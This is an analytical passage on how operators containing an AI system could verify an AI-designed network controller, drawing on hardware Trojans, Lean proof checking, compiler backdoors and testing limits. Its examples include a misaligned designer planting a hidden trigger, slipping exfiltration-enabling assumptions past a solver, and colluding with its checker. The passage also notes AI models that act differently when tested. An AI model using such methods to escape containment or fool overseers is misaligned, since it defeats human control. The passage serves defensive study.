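Even a flawless proof applies only to the design file, not to the chip that operators install. Most companies that design chips send their files to an outside factory, where someone could alter them before production. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images could reveal such changes, which engineers call hardware Trojans.

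The researchers used four chips, with features ranging from 90 nanometers down to 28. They could not alter chips that already existed, so they altered the design files instead and looked for mismatches between the files and the chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. For each chip, one team made ten small changes at random positions, adding four cells and replacing six. A cell is a small block of circuitry that performs a simple logical operation, and the four chips had about 3.4 million in all.

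A second team had to find the changes without knowing where they were. It ground and etched away the back of each chip and took thousands of images of the bottom layer with an electron microscope. An algorithm then compared each cell with a reference image of its type and searched for working cells in places where the design had only filler. The imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the comparison took at most about five hours.

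The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three it missed were replacements on the 28-nanometer chip. There were also 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. That total is small for 3.4 million cells, but it still leaves a person with hundreds of images to look at.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later reanalyzed the same images using the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections inside each cell. Their method missed none of the planted changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But when they compared the cell types with one another, they found some that do different things yet look the same. On the 28-nanometer chip, the method could not tell five such pairs apart. Most of the closest matches on that chip were between cells with opposite functions, such as one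 that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it.

Puschner and colleagues had chosen positions at random, while a knowledgeable attacker would pick these lookalikes. To demonstrate such an attack, Dorschel and colleagues swapped just two cells in the 28-nanometer layout of a small open-source processor. The circuit that checks whether a program may use protected functions then always granted access. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chip, but images of the individual cells indicate that this kind of inspection would have missed the swap. Designers can avoid most of this risk by leaving the lookalike cells out of important chips.

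Inspection has two further limits. It destroys the chip, so the operators could examine only a sample from a batch and would have to assume that the controller they installed was the same. Both studies also assume that the design is trustworthy and that only the factory or someone handling the files is hostile. An AI-designed controller could have a hidden trigger in the design itself, and a chip made to that design would match its layout, so comparing the two would not reveal the trigger.

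### When AI designs and checks

AI now helps design whole chips. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that it developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the core design. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design and optimization, and the company planned to start using the chip by the end of the year. A model's work could therefore affect the chips its successors run on.

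OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a design is ready for manufacture, in nine months. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual time for an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months. The comparison may overstate Jalapeño's speed, since Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of design work to mid-2024. It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI, because OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams.

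OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped optimize the arithmetic circuits, much as AlphaEvolve had done for Google. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the models had improved components "that humans have already optimized". OpenAI also credits AI with shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification, but does not explain whether the AI wrote the tests, ran them or judged the results. These roles carry very different risks.

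Companies that supply design tools are combining the roles of designing and checking chips. In September 2026, Synopsys, a leading supplier, announced AI agents that can plan and carry out long engineering tasks. According to the company's statement in Design & Reuse, *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, one platform covers verification and implementation, which turns a design into a physical layout. Synopsys claims that customers have reached verification closure, when a team judges that it has checked enough, up to 50 times faster. Two days later, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reported that this specialized model will operate the design tools. Siemens is also working on agent workflows, which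 Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* describes as "self-verifying".

A second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose 1 design in 100 contains a fault and an independent checker misses 5 percent of faults. Then 1 design in 2,000 gets through with a fault. If half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it will miss all of those, and about 1 design in 190 will get through with a fault. These numbers are only an illustration, but models' errors can overlap strongly, as those of Kohli's nine AI judges did. A misaligned model could get a fault past the check without a shared misunderstanding. If the same model designs and checks the controller, the designing copy can predict what the checking copy will look for, or the two can cooperate.

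Synopsys says that its agents rely on its established design and simulation tools. This keeps the checks somewhat independent of the agents, since a solver gives the same result whether a person or an agent starts it, as long as the operators get that result directly from the solver. An agent can run many checks overnight without weakening them if it passes on the solver's own records.

The risk is greater when an agent decides what the solver should prove. Engineers usually tell a solver which inputs it may ignore, because many combinations can never occur in the finished machine. The narrower adder in the TPU example passes an equivalence check only if the solver may assume that nobody will sum more than 256 products, which is reasonable if the rest of the chip guarantees it. But suppose the system that designed the network controller also writes the assumptions for checking it, and one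 line among thousands rules out the sequence of data that opens a path to the internet. The solver would then return a valid proof that the controller never lets data out, even though that sequence would still open the path.

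## Proofs accepted because a computer checked them

Mathematicians have gone further than chip designers in accepting work that nobody can follow. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the spacing of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge made it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. A day later, the communities that maintain the proof-checking software certified the proof as correct. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody understood the proof at that point.

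The data center's operators would like to accept the new controller the same way, because a computer checked it. Mathematics is the most favorable case for this approach because a mathematical statement has an exact meaning and a valid proof settles it permanently.

Mathematicians also had practical reasons to turn to computers. Like Hardwig's physicists, they rely on far more results than they can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". Referees cannot always settle whether a proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to have a computer check all of it.

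### How a small program checks a long proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants, the most popular of which is Lean.

An author can find a Lean proof by any means, including an AI's guesswork. Lean turns the result into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. For example, write S(x) for the number after x, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then goes as follows:

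1. 2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)), by the second rule.
2. S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)), by the second rule again.
3. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by the first rule, and S(S(2)) is 4.

If the author had dropped an S, the kernel would have rejected the proof. The check doesn't depend on any explanation of why the proof takes the route it does. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a name.

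Readers can accept the kernel's result without following the proof or trusting its author. They still have to trust that the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, and that the statement it checked, including all its definitions, is the one they care about. They also have to look at the axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, because an author could cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

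A month before Alpöge's release, OpenAI gave mathematicians hundreds of AI proofs to judge, some with Lean code and some without. On October 6, it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an internal model. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

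The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the withdrawn ones had none. This is weak evidence that checking helps, because a single error caused all three withdrawals, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. The way the kernel works is better evidence, because a wrong sign in a formal proof makes some step invalid, and the kernel rejects it.

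Buzzard wanted readers to ask four questions before believing that Lean had confirmed an AI's theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them for Alpöge's proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in words? Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already had a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Alpöge could not adjust it to suit the proof.
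2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw steps.

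The checkers ran on an inert copy of the steps because compiling a Lean file can also run programs hidden in it, which a hostile author could use to interfere with the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard for an opinion on its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he similarly put the code in a sandbox in case it deleted files. The computer then ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The loan was reasonable between colleagues, but the operators should not accept a check that ran on a machine the requesting system controlled.

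Anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the check of the Riemann proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the raw steps, about 62 gigabytes of them, with instructions. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One checker took just over three minutes and another took about 28. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, on a proof that Claude had helped to write. This would be a serious weakness, but other people have run the checks too.

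### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows how easily someone could misstate it in Lean. A single line stating it for all "natural numbers" looks like Fermat's theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Anyone who tried to prove the line would fail and might then notice the mistake. But if someone asked an AI whether the line was true, the AI could refute it at once with a = b = c = 0, and the kernel would rightly accept the refutation. A careless reader might conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem had been disproved.

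A specification for the network controller could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the engineers ask for a proof of this property:

*Whenever the halt command is on and the controller is ready, all chips stop within 100 clock cycles.*

A controller that is never ready satisfies this requirement without stopping any chips. The proof is valid and one line long. To exclude this design, the engineers would have to also require the controller to always be ready soon after it starts.

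Some of OpenAI's Lean files prove less than the papers they accompany. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 42 percent as having a complete certificate, but warned that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard reported that in about 38 of 290 cases the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily be misled.

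Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a line or two to state in Mathlib, which already defines the function it concerns, but one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

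This is sensible for honest mistakes, because a slip in a definition will usually make a difficult theorem false. It gives no protection against a misaligned system that writes the definitions, which can choose wrong ones that make the statement provable. For the controller, "outside address" and "halted" would need definitions, and a small gap in either could leave the system a way out.

People can reduce this risk by fixing the statement before the system starts work. *Comparator*, a tool for Lean, supports this. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, illustrates it with a challenge file that asks for a number called "large" and a proof that it is greater than 37. The solution supplies 38 and a proof. The system cannot change the statement, but it could have supplied any number above 37. It could likewise choose every feature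 of the controller that the engineers forgot to mention.

### When the AI also speeds up the check

Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley used AlphaEvolve in hardness of approximation, the branch of theoretical computer science concerned with how close fast methods can get to the best answer on problems that seem too hard to solve exactly. They found complete checks too slow for a long search.

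One such problem, MAX-4-CUT, is to sort the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) proved that guaranteeing 98.7 percent of the maximum number of such links is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can do it unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The lowest figure previously proved NP-hard was 98.83 percent.

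Their proof depends on a gadget, a small structure that translates part of one problem into part of another. A textbook gadget replaces one condition on three variables with ten simpler conditions. If the original condition holds, seven of the ten can hold at the same time, and if it fails, at most six can. That gadget has four variables, so a person could check all 16 cases by hand. AlphaEvolve's gadget for MAX-4-CUT has 19 variables, each with four possible values, which gives about 275 billion combinations. Some of its links are weighted up to 1,429 times as heavily as others. Nagda and colleagues do not think people would have found this gadget by hand.

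Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, explain how a finite object like this can support a theorem about networks of every size. People had already proved that any gadget with certain properties yields such a theorem. AlphaEvolve changed only the gadget, so only the gadget needed a new check.

To search for larger gadgets, the researchers had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checking program as well. Because they rewarded it for speed, they had to prevent it from producing a checker that was fast but wrong. Each new checker had to give correct answers on a collection of test networks, and a separate language model had to judge its code correct. Neither safeguard was strict enough alone, but human inspection found that the two together were. For the largest test networks, the researchers could not compute the right answers by the slow method, so they used answers from earlier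 checkers AlphaEvolve had written.

The final checker was about 10,000 times faster, taking about a second for a gadget of this size. By that ratio, the plain method would have taken nearly three hours. The researchers used the fast checker only for the search and confirmed the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, which goes through every combination. A flaw in the fast checker could have wasted their time or hidden a better gadget, but it could not have made the theorem false.

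The operators could follow the same rule. The requesting system may use its own tests while it works on the controller, but the operators should base the decision to install it on a trusted checker, even if that check takes days.

### Who checks the checker

In July 2026, Lean's own kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a simple rule for halving and tripling numbers. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes de Moura's account, the proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. The developers issued a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

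In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. A kernel with this bug could therefore have certified any statement, including a false claim that a controller never leaks.

A second checker offers limited protection against a hostile author. Release notes from Lean (2026) report that an independent checker called *nanoda* did not have this bug but had an unrelated one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers with different bugs will rarely make the same mistake on a proof written in good faith, but a hostile author can look for one proof that triggers a bug in each. A more capable system would presumably be better at finding such a proof.

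Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, *con-leche* and *con-ron*, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false statement, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland found that older versions of both gave no result on Alpöge's proof because they did not support one construction in it. A newer version of *con-leche* accepted the proof. Operators whose trusted checker gives no result on a request should be wary of extending it just for that request, because any extension may introduce a bug, and the requesting system would have chosen what to extend.

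Even a checker with a flawless design depends on the chip that runs it and on the compiler, the program that translated its source code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could hide an alteration that its source code did not contain. He described a compiler altered to add a secret password to the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this alteration, so he added a second, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code. Neither program's source would contain the alterations, but every new compiler would still add the password.

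The login program is the hidden trigger here. A compiler could also use a proof checker as the trigger, and make it accept one particular false proof. Reading the checker's source would not reveal this.

David A. Wheeler developed a remedy, which a 2009 dissertation sets out in full. It uses a second compiler that somebody else wrote:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
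2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

Two compilers rarely translate code identically, so the program from step 1 will contain different instructions from the suspect compiler. But it should behave as the source code requires, so in step 2 it should produce exactly what an untampered version of the suspect compiler would produce from its own source. A difference may have a harmless cause, such as a time stamp in the file. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. The second compiler can be slow and may even have other bugs. Wheeler confirmed a match for GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and detected a compiler with a planted trick.

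People still have to read the source code, because the method shows only that the compiled program matches it. They also need a second, independent compiler. If AI systems have rewritten most current compilers, the operators might do best to keep one from before such systems existed.

Thompson warned that the same trick could also be hidden in the microcode that controls a processor. Wheeler's comparison could then fail, because both compilers might run on the same altered hardware. If an AI that requests a hardware change has already helped design the chips that run the proof checker, the checker is not independent of it. The operators should keep some machines that the AI had no part in designing and use those to check its requests.

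### Requiring proofs of AI systems

Some researchers would require proofs for any use of powerful AI. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes that hardware should run only code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Neural networks are usually too complicated for people to prove much about them, so the paper suggests using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary programs, with proofs.

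This proposal is appealing because it does not require overseers to be as capable as the system. Given some time, a small program can check a proof even if finding it took extraordinary ability. No system, however intelligent, can make a sound checker accept a proof of a false statement. The operators could set the forty pages aside and ask for a proof about the controller. In another family of proposals, AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge, which is something like giving the judge a proof and having them read only part of it.

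*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides such a guarantee into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. For the controller, the world model would describe the chips, the cables and anything else that could carry a signal.

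The work of writing proofs used to be a serious obstacle. Hales's project on the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 26 times as long but took 11 days in 2026. Proofs about a network controller may soon take little work as well, and the hard part will then be deciding what to prove.

The operators' main concern is that the new controller should not weaken containment, but nobody knows how to state that requirement exactly for the physical world. A proof about network messages would not cover information that the system might send through radio emissions or power use, or by persuading an engineer to carry a file out of the building. The specification would need to cover every such route, including ones that physicists have not thought of. The proof would also depend on a model of the world, and it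 could not establish that the model is true.

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof assumed that the processor worked as described. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from the timing of ordinary processors. The proof did not cover timing, so the attacks did not depend on a mistake in it.

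Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many useful properties, such as "the chips stop within 100 cycles of a halt command", are much easier to specify than the survival of humanity, and that researchers can begin with those. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect a perfect world model either. They would allow for uncertainty by considering a range of possible models, and would monitor the system in use, switching to a simple backup if events departed from what the model allowed.

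Engineers can also change the physical setup to match the model used in the proof. A glass fiber with a light source only at the operators' end can carry a halt command to the chips but no data back. Shielding and a steady power supply would remove some other routes for data to escape. It is easier to prove something about a simplified room than to describe every way data could leave an ordinary one.

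These replies make a good case for requiring proofs of narrow properties. But operators would still have no proof that containment as a whole is no weaker, and a long list of proved properties could make them overconfident about whatever is missing from it. Like a formal proof, the forty-page justification relies on assumptions about the physical world, but it may leave them unstated. In a formal proof, the system must at least list them, and engineers may be able to test some of them without following the proof.

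### What no general procedure can decide

A different objection is that such proofs are impossible in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

The argument builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer it. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

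Now suppose that a procedure called Harm could always tell whether a program will hurt someone. Take any program T with an input I, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anybody.
2. If T finishes, it does something harmful.

This new program harms people exactly when T halts. Applying Harm to it would therefore reveal whether T halts, for any T and any I. Since no procedure can do that, Harm cannot exist.

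Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this includes whether two programs halt on exactly the same inputs. Chip designers still compare circuits routinely, so the theorem need not rule out comparing an old controller with a new one.

They can do so because the theorems concern arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, and a circuit has a fixed amount. With 20 bits of memory, a circuit has about a million possible states, and a computer can explore them all. With 1,000 bits, it has about 10³⁰¹, far too many to explore one by one, so a checker must find a pattern that covers them all at once. This can take an enormous amount of computation, but the halting problem does not make it impossible.

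The theorem also assumes that the procedure must always give the right answer, so it does not apply to a checker that can report "not proved". The operators could install only designs that come with a valid proof and refuse the rest, including some safe ones.

Work on the "busy beaver" problem shows how much people can prove in particular cases of a problem that no general procedure can solve. The task is to find which very simple machine with a given number of states writes the most symbols before it halts. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to illustrate how hard containment would be. They noted that the best five-state machine then known halted after 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody had settled whether about 40 others ever halt. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that question for every five-state machine and confirmed the record with a computer-checked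 proof. Nobody is close to doing the same for six-state machines.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argued that it could not help to contain a superintelligence, which must be able to run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. This is a strong argument against trying to prove that the whole AI system will never do harm. It is much weaker against proofs about the controller, which only needs to block some messages, pass others and carry a halt command. The controller does not need to run arbitrary programs or use information about problems such as epidemics or poverty.

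Engineers can make it easier to prove that such a device behaves as intended by giving it little memory, a fixed list of permitted messages and no way to accept updates. They could then ask the system to fix the leak within those limits and supply the proof. A design that depends on delicate timing across thousands of chips might not meet them. If the system replied that no simpler design would work, the operators could not tell whether this was true and might have to choose between a known leak and a controller they could not check.

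## Radio chips that work and that their designers cannot explain

Engineers sometimes adopt a design without a proof or an explanation because it performs well when they measure it. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras described in *Nature Communications* how they used AI to design wireless chips. The trade magazine The Engineer quotes Sengupta, who led the research, on the shapes the AI produced: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

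The chips handle millimeter waves, which are radio waves at the very high frequencies that some 5G phones and car radars use. Transistors on the chip amplify the signal, while flat metal shapes around them guide it, split it or send it into the air. At these frequencies the metal's exact outline matters and neighboring pieces disturb one another, so designers tend to start from a familiar template and adjust its dimensions. An earlier paper from Sengupta's group, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, describes this as slow work that relies on trying many values in turn or on an expert's experience.

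Templates also leave out nearly every possible shape. If a designer divides a small patch of chip into 25 rows of 25 tiles, and each tile can be metal or bare, there are 2^625 possible layouts. That is about 10^188, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

### From a wanted signal to a shape

Sengupta's group starts from the behavior it wants and searches for a shape that produces it, an approach engineers call inverse design. The group describes the behavior with scattering parameters, numbers that give the strength of the signal leaving each connection of a device when a signal enters at one of them. A value of 0.9 from input to output means that 81 percent of the power (0.9 × 0.9) gets through.

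Suppose the engineers want a filter that passes signals at 30 gigahertz and blocks them at 60, with target values of 0.9 and 0.1. The search then runs as follows:

1. A computer draws a large pool of random layouts.
2. A neural network predicts the scattering parameters of each.
3. The computer measures how far each prediction is from the target. A layout with predicted values of 0.8 and 0.2 has a squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. One with 0.9 and 0.5 has an error of 0.16, so it does worse despite matching the first target exactly.
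4. The computer keeps the best layouts, changes them at random to make a new pool, and returns to step 2.

This resembles AlphaEvolve's search, except that the changes are random rather than proposed by a language model. The neural network makes the search fast. MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* explains that the network replaces a simulator that would have to solve the equations of electromagnetism for every layout. Designing a structure 300 micrometers across took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

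The emulator can be wrong, and a search tends to find its errors. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026), which describes another system for designing radio circuits, reports that adding a single metal tile to a layout changed its response substantially. Neural networks tend to smooth over such jumps, so a search that tries thousands of layouts and keeps the most promising will pick out some that the network overrates, although nothing in the process is trying to deceive anyone. Saha and colleagues keep the full simulator as the final check, much as the researchers working on the MAX-4-CUT gadgets went back to their slow program before accepting a result.

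Sengupta's group also got many designs that did not work, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. The researchers had some of the chips made in a 90-nanometer commercial process, and their measured performance exceeded that of existing designs. The group's conference paper *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024) reports that one amplifier's gain stayed within 3 decibels of its peak, or at least half the peak value, from 23.6 to 37.3 gigahertz.

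The group has since automated more of the work. In *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2025) combined inverse design with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to produce amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 gigahertz. By June 2026 the group was using a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates pictures from random noise, which took about six minutes to design a structure ready for manufacture. In *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Toohey (2026) reports Sengupta's claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Sengupta compared one amplifier's layout to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code".

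### What the designers still know

Sengupta's remark is easy to overread, because the researchers do know the physics, and a simulator can calculate what each shape will do to a signal. But they know very little about why a design works. They cannot explain what a given part of the metal does, and they could not predict the effect of moving one tile without rerunning the simulator.

People understand ordinary designs because they built them from pieces they already understood, and an AI can work that way too. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 use the industry's usual design tools to semi-autonomously design the parts of a transmitter for 240 to 251 gigahertz. A radio engineer would recognize all of these parts, which include an oscillator, a frequency doubler and a bowtie antenna. Saha and colleagues also point out that many different layouts can have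 nearly the same response, and they would prefer an interpretable one. The data center's operators could reasonably send back the new controller and ask for a version made of familiar parts, even if that version ran a little slower.

Measurement is also unusually informative about a metal shape because doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. Since any radio signal is a mixture of frequencies, engineers who have measured the shape at closely spaced frequencies can work out how it will treat every signal in that range. The shape cannot store a message and compare it with a secret one. The transistors in amplifiers distort strong signals, so engineers also have to test amplifiers at different power levels. A network controller has none of this regularity, because changing one bit of a message can change everything the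 controller does next.

### Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit

A circuit can also work for reasons that do not appear in its diagram. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented the best-known example at a conference in 1996 and reported it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He is not the Ken Thompson who gave the compiler lecture.

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can reconnect by loading new settings, and he limited the search to a corner of 100 cells. The circuit had no clock to time the tones. Each cell passes a signal on in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible.

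The search began with 50 random settings. A computer loaded each setting into the real chip, played the chip ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the setting by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. Settings with higher scores were more likely to be used to produce the next 50. After two to three weeks and about 5,000 generations, the best circuit's output switched between 5 volts and 0 volts with no visible error.

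To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit performed worse. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. One had an output connected to nothing, and fixing it made the circuit much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had intended the cells to behave as logic gates, but the search was not limited to that behavior and used whatever the transistors did.

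An equivalence check compares circuits as logic, so it would have allowed an engineer to delete the unconnected cells, and the real circuit would then have failed. The operators face the opposite danger, because a controller could pass information between two parts that its diagram shows as separate, and a proof about the diagram would not rule this out.

Thompson's automatic search for unneeded cells could miss small losses that added up. Fixing any one of certain cells in a corner at a constant value reduced performance too little for the test to detect, but fixing all of them caused a noticeable loss. He had to watch the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch occasional spikes. Operators could similarly weaken containment a good deal by approving a series of small changes that each have no measurable effect on it.

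The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the range of temperatures the chip had been through during the search, which spanned about 10 degrees Celsius and centered on 31 degrees. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb, the output for one tone began dropping out a small part of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 degrees by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the other tone had a similar problem. Moving the design to a different corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent. However, another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

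To get sturdier circuits, Thompson planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He was not certain this would work, because no experiment could cover every combination of conditions.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose a design fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet. The chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n tests without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that limit is about 0.1 percent.

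People can use this rule without understanding the design, and it applies equally to a radio chip, a vaccine and a forty-page controller. But the test conditions have to be a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the device. Running more tests at 31 degrees would not have revealed how Thompson's circuit behaved at 43.

Even a very low bound on the failure rate can allow many failures on a busy device. A million clean tests of the controller would put its failure rate below about 3 in a million, but if it handled a billion messages a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures daily. If a failure let data leave the building, the operators could not retrieve it, whereas a phone can resend a message that its amplifier has garbled.

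### A trigger built to survive testing

Sengupta's search produced many faulty layouts but, unlike a misaligned designer, it had no reason to hide the faults where nobody would measure.

Suppose the new controller opens a path to the internet whenever it receives one particular 64-bit number. As with the 32-bit multiplier, there are 2^64 possible inputs. A tester who tries a billion different numbers every second for a year covers about 3.2 × 10^16 of them, or roughly 0.17 percent, and has a 99.8 percent chance of missing the trigger. By the 3/n rule, the tester could then correctly report that the controller fails on fewer than one input in 10^16, but this would offer no reassurance, because anyone who knows the number can send it on purpose.

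A designer who expected more testing equipment could defeat it by using a longer number. A thousand such testers could try every 64-bit number in about seven months, but trying every 128-bit number would take them about 10^19 years. Each added bit doubles the work of testing and requires very little extra circuitry. The controller could also count its hours of operation and work normally for longer than any test would last, much as some AI models behave differently when they detect a test.

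The operators may not be able to find the trigger by examining the design. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some planted flaws cannot feasibly be detected. The proofs concern trained models, so it may still be possible to check a small logic circuit exhaustively. But if the controller contained a neural network to decide which traffic looked suspicious, a thorough inspection that found nothing would be weak evidence that there was no trigger.

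### Removing a flaw without finding it

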